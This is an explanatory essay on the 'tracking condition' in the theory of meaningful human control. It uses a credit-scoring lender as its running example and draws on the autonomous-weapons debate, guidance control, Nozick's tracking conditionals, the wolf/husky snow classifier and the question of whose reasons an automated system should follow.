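# The tracking condition for meaningful human control of automated decision-making

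## Automated decisions and the idea of meaningful human control

Automated decision-making means reaching a decision about a person or a case wholly or partly by computer. Meaningful human control is a standard that requires humans to have the kind of control that lets them properly answer for what a system does. Having a person nearby who can press a button is not enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a theory of this standard with two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. The tracing condition requires at least one human to understand the system and to understand that others may hold them responsible for it. A "reason" is a consideration that counts for or against a decision, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human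 control* (Kozlovski, 2025) points out that writers in this field also use the word for goals, plans, norms and values.

### A loan decision by score and cut-off

Lending is a convenient example because the automated part is simple. Before credit scoring, a loan officer assessed each applicant. *Credit scoring in microfinance* (Bumacov, Ashta and Singh, 2017) quotes a 1940 study by Chapman and colleagues in which the officer judges who is likely to default "on the basis of experience, and to some extent intuition". Income and net worth helped the officer assess an applicant's ability to repay, while willingness to repay was judged by character.

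Scoring replaces most of that weighing with a computation. The applicant fills in a form, the lender adds records from a credit bureau, and a statistical model uses the data to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within some period, typically twelve months according to Osterrieder (2025). The lender refuses the application if the estimate is above a cut-off and otherwise grants the loan. *The Credit Scoring Problem*, a chapter of an online textbook, treats the two steps as strictly separate, with the probability as only an input to the decision about whether to lend, at what price and up to what limit.

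People still exercise judgement in this process, but they do so before any particular applicant applies, when they choose the data, define default and set the cut-off. Suppose the head of credit believed that a short time in the current job signals a risk of default, and her staff built the model accordingly. The model will apply that assumption even when nobody is in the office, and will keep applying it after she has changed her mind unless somebody changes the model. Here the head of credit is the overseer, the person or role whose reasons the process ought to follow.

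### From weapons to civilian decisions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Talk of "human control" over weapons was already common. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds it in a 2012 US Defense Department directive, among other places, and credits the longer phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group.

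In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to this promise by comparing it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and held that this could be lawful. The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" only means that a person sets some parameters of the mission in advance. Article 36 thought that clearly insufficient and asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. This would require that the people involved have adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects, that a human operator start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assessed the information and carried out the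 attack be accountable for the outcome.

It is easier to see what the word "meaningful" rules out than what it requires. For Article 36 (2015), control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. A human fires the weapon, but hardly anyone would call that control. They compare this person with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers for information. The pilot also presses a button, but knows something about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and uses that knowledge to judge whether to fire.

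In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) add a requirement for human control that is close to tracking. Under this requirement, if the user's goal changes, the system must align with the new goal and the user must be able to see that it has done so. They presented this as one of several elements in a briefing for diplomats, without a supporting theory.

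Many states welcomed the idea of meaningful human control at a UN meeting in May 2014, though others said it needed more work. Its vagueness probably helped it gain support. UNIDIR found the concept attractive even without a precise definition, but Horowitz and Scharre worried that without one it would be a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says bluntly that nobody knows what the concept means in practice.

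The idea spread to civilian life before that was settled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control and accountability deserve protection wherever life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy is at stake, since traffic accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect people as much as military operations do. They say their ideas also apply to automated decision-making based on machine learning. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists discussions of automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, and works through its own hiring case. A program scores video interviews, the employer sets a passing threshold, and the list of candidates for the next round is compiled automatically. Neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

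This arrangement is the same as the lender's, except that it uses a different score. It also shows where the military model no longer fits. Article 36 wanted a human act at the start of every attack, but a lender automates its decisions to avoid needing a human act for every application. Either such lending is outside human control by definition, or the theory has to explain how people can control decisions without making each one themselves.

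### What the phrase was meant to capture

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the idea that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person can be present and able to intervene in some part of a process, yet have no influence on the parts that matter more morally, or lack the information or options to do anything useful. For example, a clerk might have to confirm every refusal on a screen. She can delay a letter, but she can't change the model or the cut-off, and she sees nothing about the applicant except the score.

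Causal influence may not be enough for meaningful control either, even when it is large and deliberate. By moving the cut-off, the manager intentionally changes the outcome for thousands of applicants. But if he doesn't really understand what the model can estimate, or isn't in a psychological state to respond properly to what he learns, he is a cause of the refusals but doesn't meaningfully control them.

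Some forms of legal liability, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal connection between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An organisation can always appoint someone to take the blame, but if that person lacked the knowledge and capacity, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the attribution to be unfair and hard to enforce in court. A theory of control therefore has to describe the conditions under which someone really is responsible, rather than simply assign responsibility.

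### Guidance control

They looked for those conditions in an older discussion about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) think responsibility requires a special human power to act free of prior causes. On this view, handing a decision to a machine seems to end responsibility for it. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, if the right kind of process produced them. This leaves open whether a process that runs partly through a computer could be the right kind.

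They chose the compatibilist theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Its central notion is guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that led to it, meaning the process by which the person came to act, is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism is moderately responsive if, faced with strong reasons to act or not to act, it can recognise them and bring the person to behave accordingly in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Kozlovski distinguishes being receptive to reasons from being reactive to them. The agoraphobic is receptive but not reactive. He knows that someone in the street needs help and that he could give it without serious risk, and he accepts that he ought to go, but he stays indoors because his phobia makes it extremely difficult to act on that reason. Powerful drugs, brain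 lesions, addiction and coercive threats can excuse people on similar grounds.

To apply the theory, one considers what the person would have done if the reasons had been different, but not whether the person could have changed those reasons. The imagined alternatives are used only to identify a disposition of the mechanism actually at work, much as one can tell that a glass is fragile by considering what would happen if it fell.

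A victim of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion may respond to reasons well enough, but the reasons are somebody else's. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require ownership, meaning that the mechanism behind a decision must be the agent's own. They hold that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it: they see that their decisions have effects in the world, they see that others may react to them morally because of those effects, and they base both beliefs on their evidence in an appropriate way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the method is random and she chose to rely on it, so she has to accept that others will hold her to account for the result.

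### The machine as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind processes inside one person's head. The 2018 paper's central proposal is that the mechanism behind an action can extend beyond the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point to work in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, including Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, which holds that human thinking can happen partly through things outside the brain. If an autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which a human acts, then the test for guidance control applies to the people, the software, the interface between them and the procedures around them as a whole.

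For the lender, this means the question is whether reasons make a difference along the whole path from the head of credit's deliberation, through the model and the cut-off, to the letter that the applicant receives. Her own open-mindedness does not settle that. If she sees that the job-tenure assumption was wrong but the refusals carry on as before, the lender as a whole is in something like the agoraphobic's position.

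The argument that a computer can be part of someone's decision mechanism seems to need much less than the extended mind thesis, which some philosophers reject. The coin is also outside the head, and nobody finds it strange to say that the toss was how she decided. The same comparison can be used to answer the objection that a computer is a tool, and is part of the mechanism only metaphorically.

Once the mechanism is enlarged in this way, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition. The enlargement also addresses the worry that humans can't control decisions they don't take one by one. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro held that control requires a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before deploying the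 weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they don't share his confidence in existing procedures, because a commander can follow every step and still not understand the weapon. A bank therefore doesn't necessarily lose control of its refusals by automating them, but a signed policy document doesn't show that it has kept control.

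### Responsibility gaps and the tracing condition

Both conditions are supposed to prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which a system causes harm and no human meets the criteria for being responsible for it. A gap is worse than not knowing whom to blame, because even a complete investigation would find nobody responsible. The term goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias observed that manufacturers or operators traditionally answer for what their machines do. When machines learn, neither can in principle predict their behaviour, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society would have to give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

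Philosophers still dispute whether responsibility gaps of this kind exist, and Kozlovski notes that the theory of meaningful human control is neutral on the question. The theory requires only the practical aim of building systems with clear lines of responsibility. A gap can arise even without unpredictable learning, since a simple scoring model with fixed weights always returns the same estimate for the same data. In lending, a gap is more likely to arise because knowledge and responsibility end up with different people.

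Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example with the same structure. The programmers know a weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one has bad intentions, yet no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its behaviour. The example would be much the same with model developers in place of the programmers and a credit manager in place of the commanders.

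The tracing condition exists to exclude such cases. Its name comes from a familiar thought about drunk drivers. At the moment of the crash the driver may be in no state to respond to anything, yet he is responsible, because the crash traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven carry the thought over from one person at two times to many people and the machines between them. In full, the condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, of whom two things are true together:

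- this person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- this person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

The requirement that the same person satisfy both clauses matters most. Without it, the gap would count as closed if the programmers had the understanding and the commanders had the sense of responsibility.

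Kozlovski asks how much understanding is enough, whether knowing how a system typically behaves suffices or one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He reports that the theory's vagueness on this point is deliberate, so that it can fit different settings. The second clause is also imprecise. Read literally, being "in a position to understand" covers a credit manager who could have grasped that she was answerable for the refusals but never thought about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are stricter when they discuss commanders, writing that a weapon may be out of control if its commanders do not in fact perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty.

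On either reading, naming a scapegoat does not satisfy the condition. Kozlovski gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed in 2018 by a self-driving Uber test car. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not by itself have achieved tracing, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a system that made it technically feasible to act on that responsibility. The condition is as much about preventing harm as about assigning responsibility afterwards, since it requires someone who is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

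Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing, and either can fail while the other holds. A bank's head of credit may understand her scoring model thoroughly and accept responsibility for its refusals, while the model keeps refusing people for reasons she no longer accepts. Tracing holds here, but tracking fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail to track with actions under the influence of drugs or a phobia, which the person causes but without the rational control that grounds responsibility. Tracing fails instead when a model follows the lender's policy faithfully, but nobody at the bank or the firm that built the model both understands it and recognizes that they must answer for it. They compare this case with that of a manipulated agent.

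## What the tracking condition requires

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the tracking condition as a requirement that a system under meaningful human control be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They add that this applies however many models, devices and layers of software stand between a person and the final effect in the world. Several of these terms need explaining before anyone could apply the condition to a lender.

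The term "responsive" comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. Kozlovski divides responsiveness into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against each other and acting on the result. Deciding by coin toss involves none of these steps, even for someone who has made the method her own, because no reason for or against either option affects how the coin lands. Relying on one good reason isn't enough either. Kozlovski's example is a hiring system that recommends a candidate purely for her experience, which is relevant but only one of the things that bear on whether she suits the job.

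The reasons have to be human, meaning that they belong to people. The machine needs no general capacity for moral understanding, so a scoring formula with a dozen fixed weights can meet the condition. Writers in this field use "reason" broadly, so "moral" reasons include considerations that few people would call moral, such as an applicant's short time in her job. The reasons can also be morally bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons.

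The phrase "relevant in the circumstances" makes the condition depend on context. To be under meaningful human control, a self-driving car has to follow the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but it doesn't have to be able to follow the laws of armed conflict. In Kozlovski's example, rain is a reason for a car to adjust its speed but is irrelevant to a career recommendation. The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant.

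The words "demonstrably and verifiably" add a demand for evidence. Suppose a lender's refusals do follow the head of credit's reasons, but nobody can check because the firm that sold the model keeps it secret. Read literally, the definition implies that these refusals are not under meaningful human control. This is surprising for a theory based on guidance control, since people control many of their own actions without being able to prove it. The demand makes more sense given that the 2018 paper is also meant to provide design requirements for engineers, who can't deliver responsiveness to a client without some way of showing that it is there.

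### Nozick and the tennis final

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to define knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in which someone has a justified true belief but still doesn't seem to know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven update one such counterexample from a textbook by Jonathan Dancy.

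A viewer is watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. She goes to the kitchen for coffee, returns to see Federer serving at match point, switches off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. While she was in the kitchen, rain had stopped play and the BBC had begun to show last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal, so the match point she saw was a year old. Later play resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't know that he had won.

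On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were not true, S would not believe it;
4. if P were true, S would believe it.

The viewer's belief does not meet condition 3. If Federer had lost this year, she would have seen the same old match point and believed the same thing. A thermometer is different, because if the room were colder the mercury would stand lower.

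Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, meaning that they describe what would happen if something were the case. An "if–then" statement in elementary logic is different because it counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Federer did win, so "if Federer lost, she does not believe that he won" is true whatever she would have believed had he lost. Similarly, "if the head of credit drops the job-tenure assumption, refusals on that ground stop", read this way, would be true of every lender whose head of credit never drops it, even if nobody there would have acted on the change.

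Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two conditionals to a military system that reports whether children are present at a target. If there were no children, the system would not report any, and if there were children, it would. They write out pairs like this only for facts and describe the response to reasons in ordinary prose, but the same form carries over. Let R be a reason of the overseer's for taking some action A, strong enough in the circumstances to settle the matter. A system tracks R if both of these hold:

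- If R held, the system would do A. (In symbols, R □→ A.)
- If R did not hold, the system would do something other than A. (¬R □→ ¬A.)

Each conditional rules out a different kind of unresponsive lender. A lender that refuses everybody passes the test for R, since it always refuses when there is reason to, but it would also refuse if there were no reason. A lender that lends to everybody never refuses without a reason, but it also lends when there is reason to refuse.

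The phrase "strong enough to settle the matter" is needed because several reasons can support the same decision. Suppose an applicant has been in her job for two months and has a string of unpaid debts. If the head of credit stopped caring about job tenure, the lender would still refuse her, and rightly, because of the debts. An unchanged decision is evidence of a tracking failure only if the change in reasons should have changed the decision.

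Sometimes the overseer's reasons make two options acceptable without selecting one. Kozlovski takes an example from Joseph Raz, of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. The conditionals don't cover such cases because no R settles the choice, so a system has to choose on some other basis. Kozlovski regards this as a gap in the theory, and it at least limits how much of a system's behaviour tracking can explain.

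### Later wordings

The 2018 paper describes tracking variously as adapting to the morally relevant features of the circumstances, covarying with a person's moral reasons, and responding to reasons and facts together. Later writers have mostly adopted the second description, covariation. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), a system is under control to the extent that it can "seamlessly co-vary its behaviour" with certain patterns of human reasoning. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also describe tracking as covariation and use the thermometer to explain it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) requires the covariation to be systematic, and a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different were the reason different.

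All of these seem intended to express the same idea as the two conditionals, but covariation alone is a weaker requirement. Suppose the head of credit decides that short job tenure shouldn't count against anyone, but a botched update meant to remove the penalty doubles it. The refusals change because her reasons changed, so the lender literally satisfies the formula of Baum and colleagues, though they clearly don't mean to allow this. The conditionals exclude this case because they specify which behaviour should go with which reason.

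*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as the adaptation of behaviour to moral features of the environment. These features include people's mental states, so the content is the same as in 2018. But elsewhere the paper describes tracking as recognising and executing human moral intentions, which is narrower, since people form an intention after weighing their reasons. It also gives the core purpose of tracking as identifying traces of human behaviour or control in a complex chain of systems, which sounds much more like the tracing condition.

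The wording in *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, does change the content of the condition. It requires the system to track whatever reasons the relevant people "would deem morally decisive". Control then depends on what people would judge if they considered the matter, even if they never have. A head of credit who inherited the job-tenure rule and never thought about it might reject it if asked. Her lender would then already be failing to track under this wording, whereas under the covariation wording it is unclear whether she yet has a reason for the model to follow.

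Several restatements also leave words out. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study, requires only that a system's behaviour track the reasons of relevant humans. Leaving out "moral" makes little difference because the word already covered so much. Leaving out "demonstrably and verifiably" matters more, because the lender with the secret model would then pass. It seems best to separate whether a lender's process tracks reasons, which depends on what it would do if the reasons were different, from whether anybody can show that it does. The 2018 definition requires both.

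### Tracking the facts and tracking the reasons

Although the definition mentions only reasons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for what they call a dual tracking relation. The system should keep the human's beliefs in line with the relevant facts, and it should follow the human's reasons and put them into effect. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes tracking as a response to both facts and reasons.

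Their illustration of a change in the commander's reasons is not as clear as it could be, because the facts change too. They imagine that, instead of children, the people at the target are young men carrying explosives, whom the military could in principle attack lawfully. A weapon that did nothing except detect children correctly might behave properly in both situations. To see whether a system follows someone's reasons, one has to change the reasons and hold the facts fixed. For example, the same applicant sends in the same form, but the head of credit no longer thinks short job tenure matters.

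A lender's model can respond to the reasons of the person in charge without responding to the facts about applicants, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a credit bureau might merge a woman's file with that of a namesake who recently defaulted. The head of credit wants to refuse people with a recent default, and the model applies her policy and would apply a new one just as reliably. But it refuses the woman, who has always paid on time. At another bank, every file is correct, down to the exact length of each applicant's job tenure, but the model gives tenure a weight that the head of credit has disagreed with since last year. More accurate data would help the woman but not the applicants at the second bank.

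The two relations are not fully independent, because a system that gets the facts wrong usually also fails to respond to the relevant reasons in that case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of Goalkeeper, a ship's defence system that they place with the British navy in the Falklands war. In their account, the system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type, although Argentina had fired it. The commanders' reason was to shoot down enemy missiles, and the system could not act on that reason because it could not recognise an enemy missile of a type that allies also used.

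Whether an instrument counts as getting the facts right also depends on what its users know. An example from the literature is a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is in the tank. For a crew who know about the bias, the gauge tracks the fuel level well, but a new crew who haven't been told will misread it. Tracking can therefore fail through a change of staff alone. The same could happen at a lender whose model somewhat overestimates every probability of default. The old head of credit might have set the cut-off to allow for this, and her successor might take the numbers at face value.

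The dual relation also connects facts to reasons, so if new information about the world would change what the overseer has reason to do, the system must accommodate that change too. This is harder to apply when the overseer is mistaken. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet, but it isn't going to rain. A helper that followed the weather would leave the umbrella at home, while one that followed her motives would pack it. The dual relation doesn't determine which helper tracks her reasons, because that depends on which kind of reason the condition is about.

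### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known example of a system that responds to the wrong thing is a classifier for photographs of wolves and huskies. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, a trained algorithm labels new pictures without error but is later found to be responding only to the snow in the background. In the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice.

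A classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Within that set, a rule that detects wolves and a rule that detects snow give the same answers, so the data could not favour one over the other. When tested on another 60 pictures, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

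| Picture | Label given | Correct? | Present in the training set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf with snow | Wolf | Yes | Yes |
| Husky without snow | Husky | Yes | Yes |
| Husky with snow | Wolf | No | No |
| Wolf without snow | Husky | No | No |

The conditionals cover all four rows, not just the upper two, where the classifier appears to recognise wolves. If the animal were a wolf, the classifier would have to label it as one, on grass as well as on snow. If it were not a wolf, the classifier would have to withhold the label, even in a snowy picture. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want both conditionals to hold in a great variety of possible situations. The snow classifier fails the first when a wolf is on grass and the second when another animal is on snow.

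People can miss this even when they see the system's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of a classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After the students saw the same pictures with explanations of the individual predictions, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the classifier artificial, but the study shows that people who see mostly correct outputs can be quite wrong about what a system is following.

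In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts contained clues that had nothing to do with religion, such as header information and authors' names, so they trained a second classifier after removing many of these clues. On held-out posts from the same newsgroups, the first classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the second 88.6%. On a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The collection had equal numbers of pages on each subject, so 57.3% isn't much better than guessing. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the classifier that responded less to what the texts were about.

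Both experiments concern only the relation to facts, since no human's reasons changed in either. They still matter for the relation to reasons, because an overseer who wants to refuse loans to people unlikely to repay is in the same position as someone who wants to find wolves. If her model has instead learned to recognise applicants sent by one particular broker, who used to bring in bad borrowers, it will appear to work very well until the broker starts bringing in good ones.

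### How much responsiveness is enough

The conditionals allow no exceptions, and no machine-learning system labels every wolf correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that systems that work with probabilities can still satisfy the condition, but they have to respond to the features of the world in a satisfactory way. In practice, people have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable a system must be to count as tracking for a given purpose.

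One way to write this down is to replace "would" by a probability. The system does A with a probability of at least *a* if R holds, and with a probability of at most *b* if R does not hold:

P(A, if R held) ≥ *a* and P(A, if R did not hold) ≤ *b*

With *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.05, for example, the system would miss a decisive reason to refuse at most one time in twenty, and would refuse without such a reason at most one time in twenty. The two tolerances need not match. A lender might accept many missed risks to avoid refusing people without a reason, or the other way round.

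A decision can track the relevant reasons and still turn out badly. Suppose a model puts an applicant's probability of default at 3%, the lender grants the loan, and she defaults. The lender still responded to the reason it had, which was that the risk was low. Such defaults are compatible with perfect tracking as long as about three in a hundred such borrowers default. If the model's weights and the cut-off are fixed, the decision itself is deterministic, and the uncertainty is about whether the borrower will repay.

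Setting *a* and *b* is not a technical matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a robot in healthcare should respond more reliably to signs of a user's distress than a robot in a shop, even though the same reason applies in both places. They want a self-driving car to be able to comply with all traffic rules always and with some unwritten conventions sometimes. Whether a system's responses are sufficient also depends on who bears the errors, which a single percentage doesn't show. A lender might respond correctly to 98% of applicants while most of the errors fall on people who recently arrived in the country.

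A system can also respond often without responding in a wide range of situations. The snow classifier could be right 99.9% of the time in a collection where nearly all the wolves stand in snow. Fischer and Ravizza already asked for a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, so a threshold for tracking has to cover range as well as frequency.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking as a criterion for assessing the extent of control, whereas the 2018 paper treated it as a condition that a system either meets or doesn't. They call the shift "subtle but substantial". It suits designers, who can try to make a system track better without deciding when it has become good enough. But someone deciding whether a lender may use a model must answer yes or no, so they still need a threshold.

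### What belongs to the system

"The system" here includes the software and the people, interfaces and procedures around it, all of which are part of the mechanism in this theory. For a self-driving car, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include the vehicle, the people, the traffic environment and the surrounding social, legal and political infrastructure, and they want every element to respond to reasons as far as possible. Even a traffic light is part of the system, because it expresses the intentions of whoever planned the junction.

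People can improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine an automated car that cannot interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists. One solution is to improve the car, and another is to give it a separate lane where it never meets them. The lane works because the conditionals have to hold only in situations the system can encounter, and the lane removes the situations in which they would fail.

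Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues develop this into what they call a moral operational design domain. In the car industry, an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. They add a moral boundary to the technical one because they distinguish what a tool can do from what people ought to do with it. A hammer can be used to injure someone, for example, but it is meant for driving nails.

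A lender could do something similar by using its model only for applicants with a salary and a few years of credit history, and sending the self-employed to a loan officer. If the officer can recognise good reasons that the model would miss, and would act on them, the lender as a whole tracks those reasons better, even though the model has not changed. Adding her does not make the system more responsive if she always follows the recommendation on her screen.

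With restricted use, even the snow classifier could be part of a system that meets the tracking condition. Suppose a zoo keeps its wolves in a snow-covered enclosure and its huskies indoors, and uses the classifier only there. Every label will be right, but whether anything tracks wolves depends on why the arrangement holds. If a keeper maintains it, and would switch the classifier off when the snow melted, then the keeper and the classifier together respond to the difference between wolves and huskies. If the arrangement is just a coincidence this winter, nothing tracks wolves, and a husky that gets out into the snow will be labeled a wolf. Similarly, a lender's restrictions support tracking only while somebody checks that applicants outside the boundary don't get through.

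The broad reading counts everything around the model as part of the system, which lets a lender answer every complaint about the model by pointing to some committee or appeals procedure that would have dealt with it. Because the condition is subjunctive, critics can ask whether the committee would in fact have changed the decision. But the broad reading makes it harder to say where the system ends and who has to answer that question.

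### Obedience and correlation

The wolf example shows that accuracy on the cases seen so far doesn't establish tracking. Obeying commands doesn't establish it either. Kozlovski imagines a passenger who tells his self-driving car to get him home in time for a football match. He obviously also wants to arrive safely, so a car that took sharp turns at high speed would follow his instruction but ignore his reasons. A system can also respond to reasons without a command, as when the car slows down in the rain.

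The weight on job tenure is in effect an old instruction, and a model can apply it perfectly without responding to the head of credit's change of mind. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make a related complaint about a notion of control common in engineering. They take it from John Michon's 1985 model of driving, which separates strategic planning, manoeuvring and moment-to-moment operation. On their reading, a car is under someone's control as long as it responds to that person at any one of these levels. They find this too undemanding, since a human who contributes only a very general plan, carried out through processes she doesn't understand, would still count as in control.

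A system that meets the tracking condition might sometimes refuse a command because the person's reasons are bad. Kozlovski thinks it sensible for a car to refuse when someone tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. He is much less sure that it should refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino with his child's college fund. If tracking meant obedience, the car would have to comply in both cases.

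Correlation is the hardest of these to distinguish from tracking, partly because statisticians also use the word "covary" for correlation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a person who accepts new jobs only because they pay more. She tracks financial gain. If better-paid jobs also tend to be more interesting, her choices will correlate with interest too, but she would turn down a fascinating job that paid less. Likewise, the mercury in a thermometer doesn't move when only the humidity changes, even in a climate where humidity and temperature usually rise together. In each case, we can find out what is being tracked by changing one factor while holding the other constant.

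An overseer's reasons can correlate closely with a lender's decisions even when she does not control those decisions. Suppose the firm that supplies the model updates it whenever the financial regulator issues new guidance, and the head of credit revises her opinions to match the same guidance. For ten years, her views and the refusals change together. Or suppose she forms her opinions about risky applicants by watching whom the model refuses. The agreement will be even closer, but only because the model influences her views. In both cases, the refusals would have been the same if she had reached a different conclusion on her own.

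## Whose reasons and which reasons a system must follow

So far the overseer has been the head of credit, but the 2018 definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant in the circumstances, and many people in and around a bank have such reasons. Later authors disagree about whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp takes the condition to be about the people who design and deploy a system, which leaves out lawmakers and the people whose cases the system decides. *Human-controllable AI* mentions designers, legislators and decision-makers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also include companies, states and society as a whole, and they allow several of these to control the same system at once.

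### One refusal, five candidates

Suppose a delivery driver applies for a £6,000 loan to replace her van. She joined her current firm two months ago. The model puts her probability of default at 9%, above the 8% cut-off, so the lender refuses her. At least five people or groups have reasons that bear on this decision.

| Candidate | Reason | What would happen if the reason were different |
| --- | --- | --- |
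| Loan officer | She has met the applicant and thinks the new job, a promotion, counts in her favour | Nothing, because the officer cannot override the score |
| Risk committee | It wants few defaults and chose the 8% cut-off for that purpose | If it wanted more lending, it would move the cut-off to 10% and the driver would get her loan |
| Model developer | He included job tenure because it improved the model's predictions | He would remove job tenure, but only at the next rebuild in eleven months |
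| Legislator | The law forbids refusals on grounds of sex or ethnic origin | If the law forbade the use of job tenure too, the bank would change the model before the law took effect |
| Applicant | She needs the van to keep earning and has a signed contract for the work | Nothing, because the form has no space for this |

The process tracks the reasons of the risk committee and the legislator, but not those of the loan officer or the applicant, who could change their minds completely without affecting the refusal. It tracks the developer's reasons only if a response after eleven months is soon enough.

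Someone has to select the people whose reasons count before anyone can apply the tracking condition. If tracking any one person's reasons were enough, nearly every automated process would pass, since somebody usually set it up for a reason and could still change it. A lending system can't track everyone's reasons when they conflict, as when a loan officer wants to grant a loan that the committee's policy is to refuse. Baum and colleagues say that the framework leaves this selection open and that the substance of meaningful human control depends on it.

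Researchers who test tracking usually stipulate whose reasons count and which ones. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* accepts that the government, regulators, the manufacturer and the driver may share control over a partly automated car, but it considers only the driver. *CARE Drive* (2026), which proposes a test for driving decisions made by models that process both images and text, describes earlier work in which researchers first defined the relevant people and their reasons, then had the car choose the path that best reflected those reasons. Stipulation makes tracking testable, but only against the reasons the researchers chose. If they leave out cyclists, a car can get a perfect result while ignoring cyclists' reasons.

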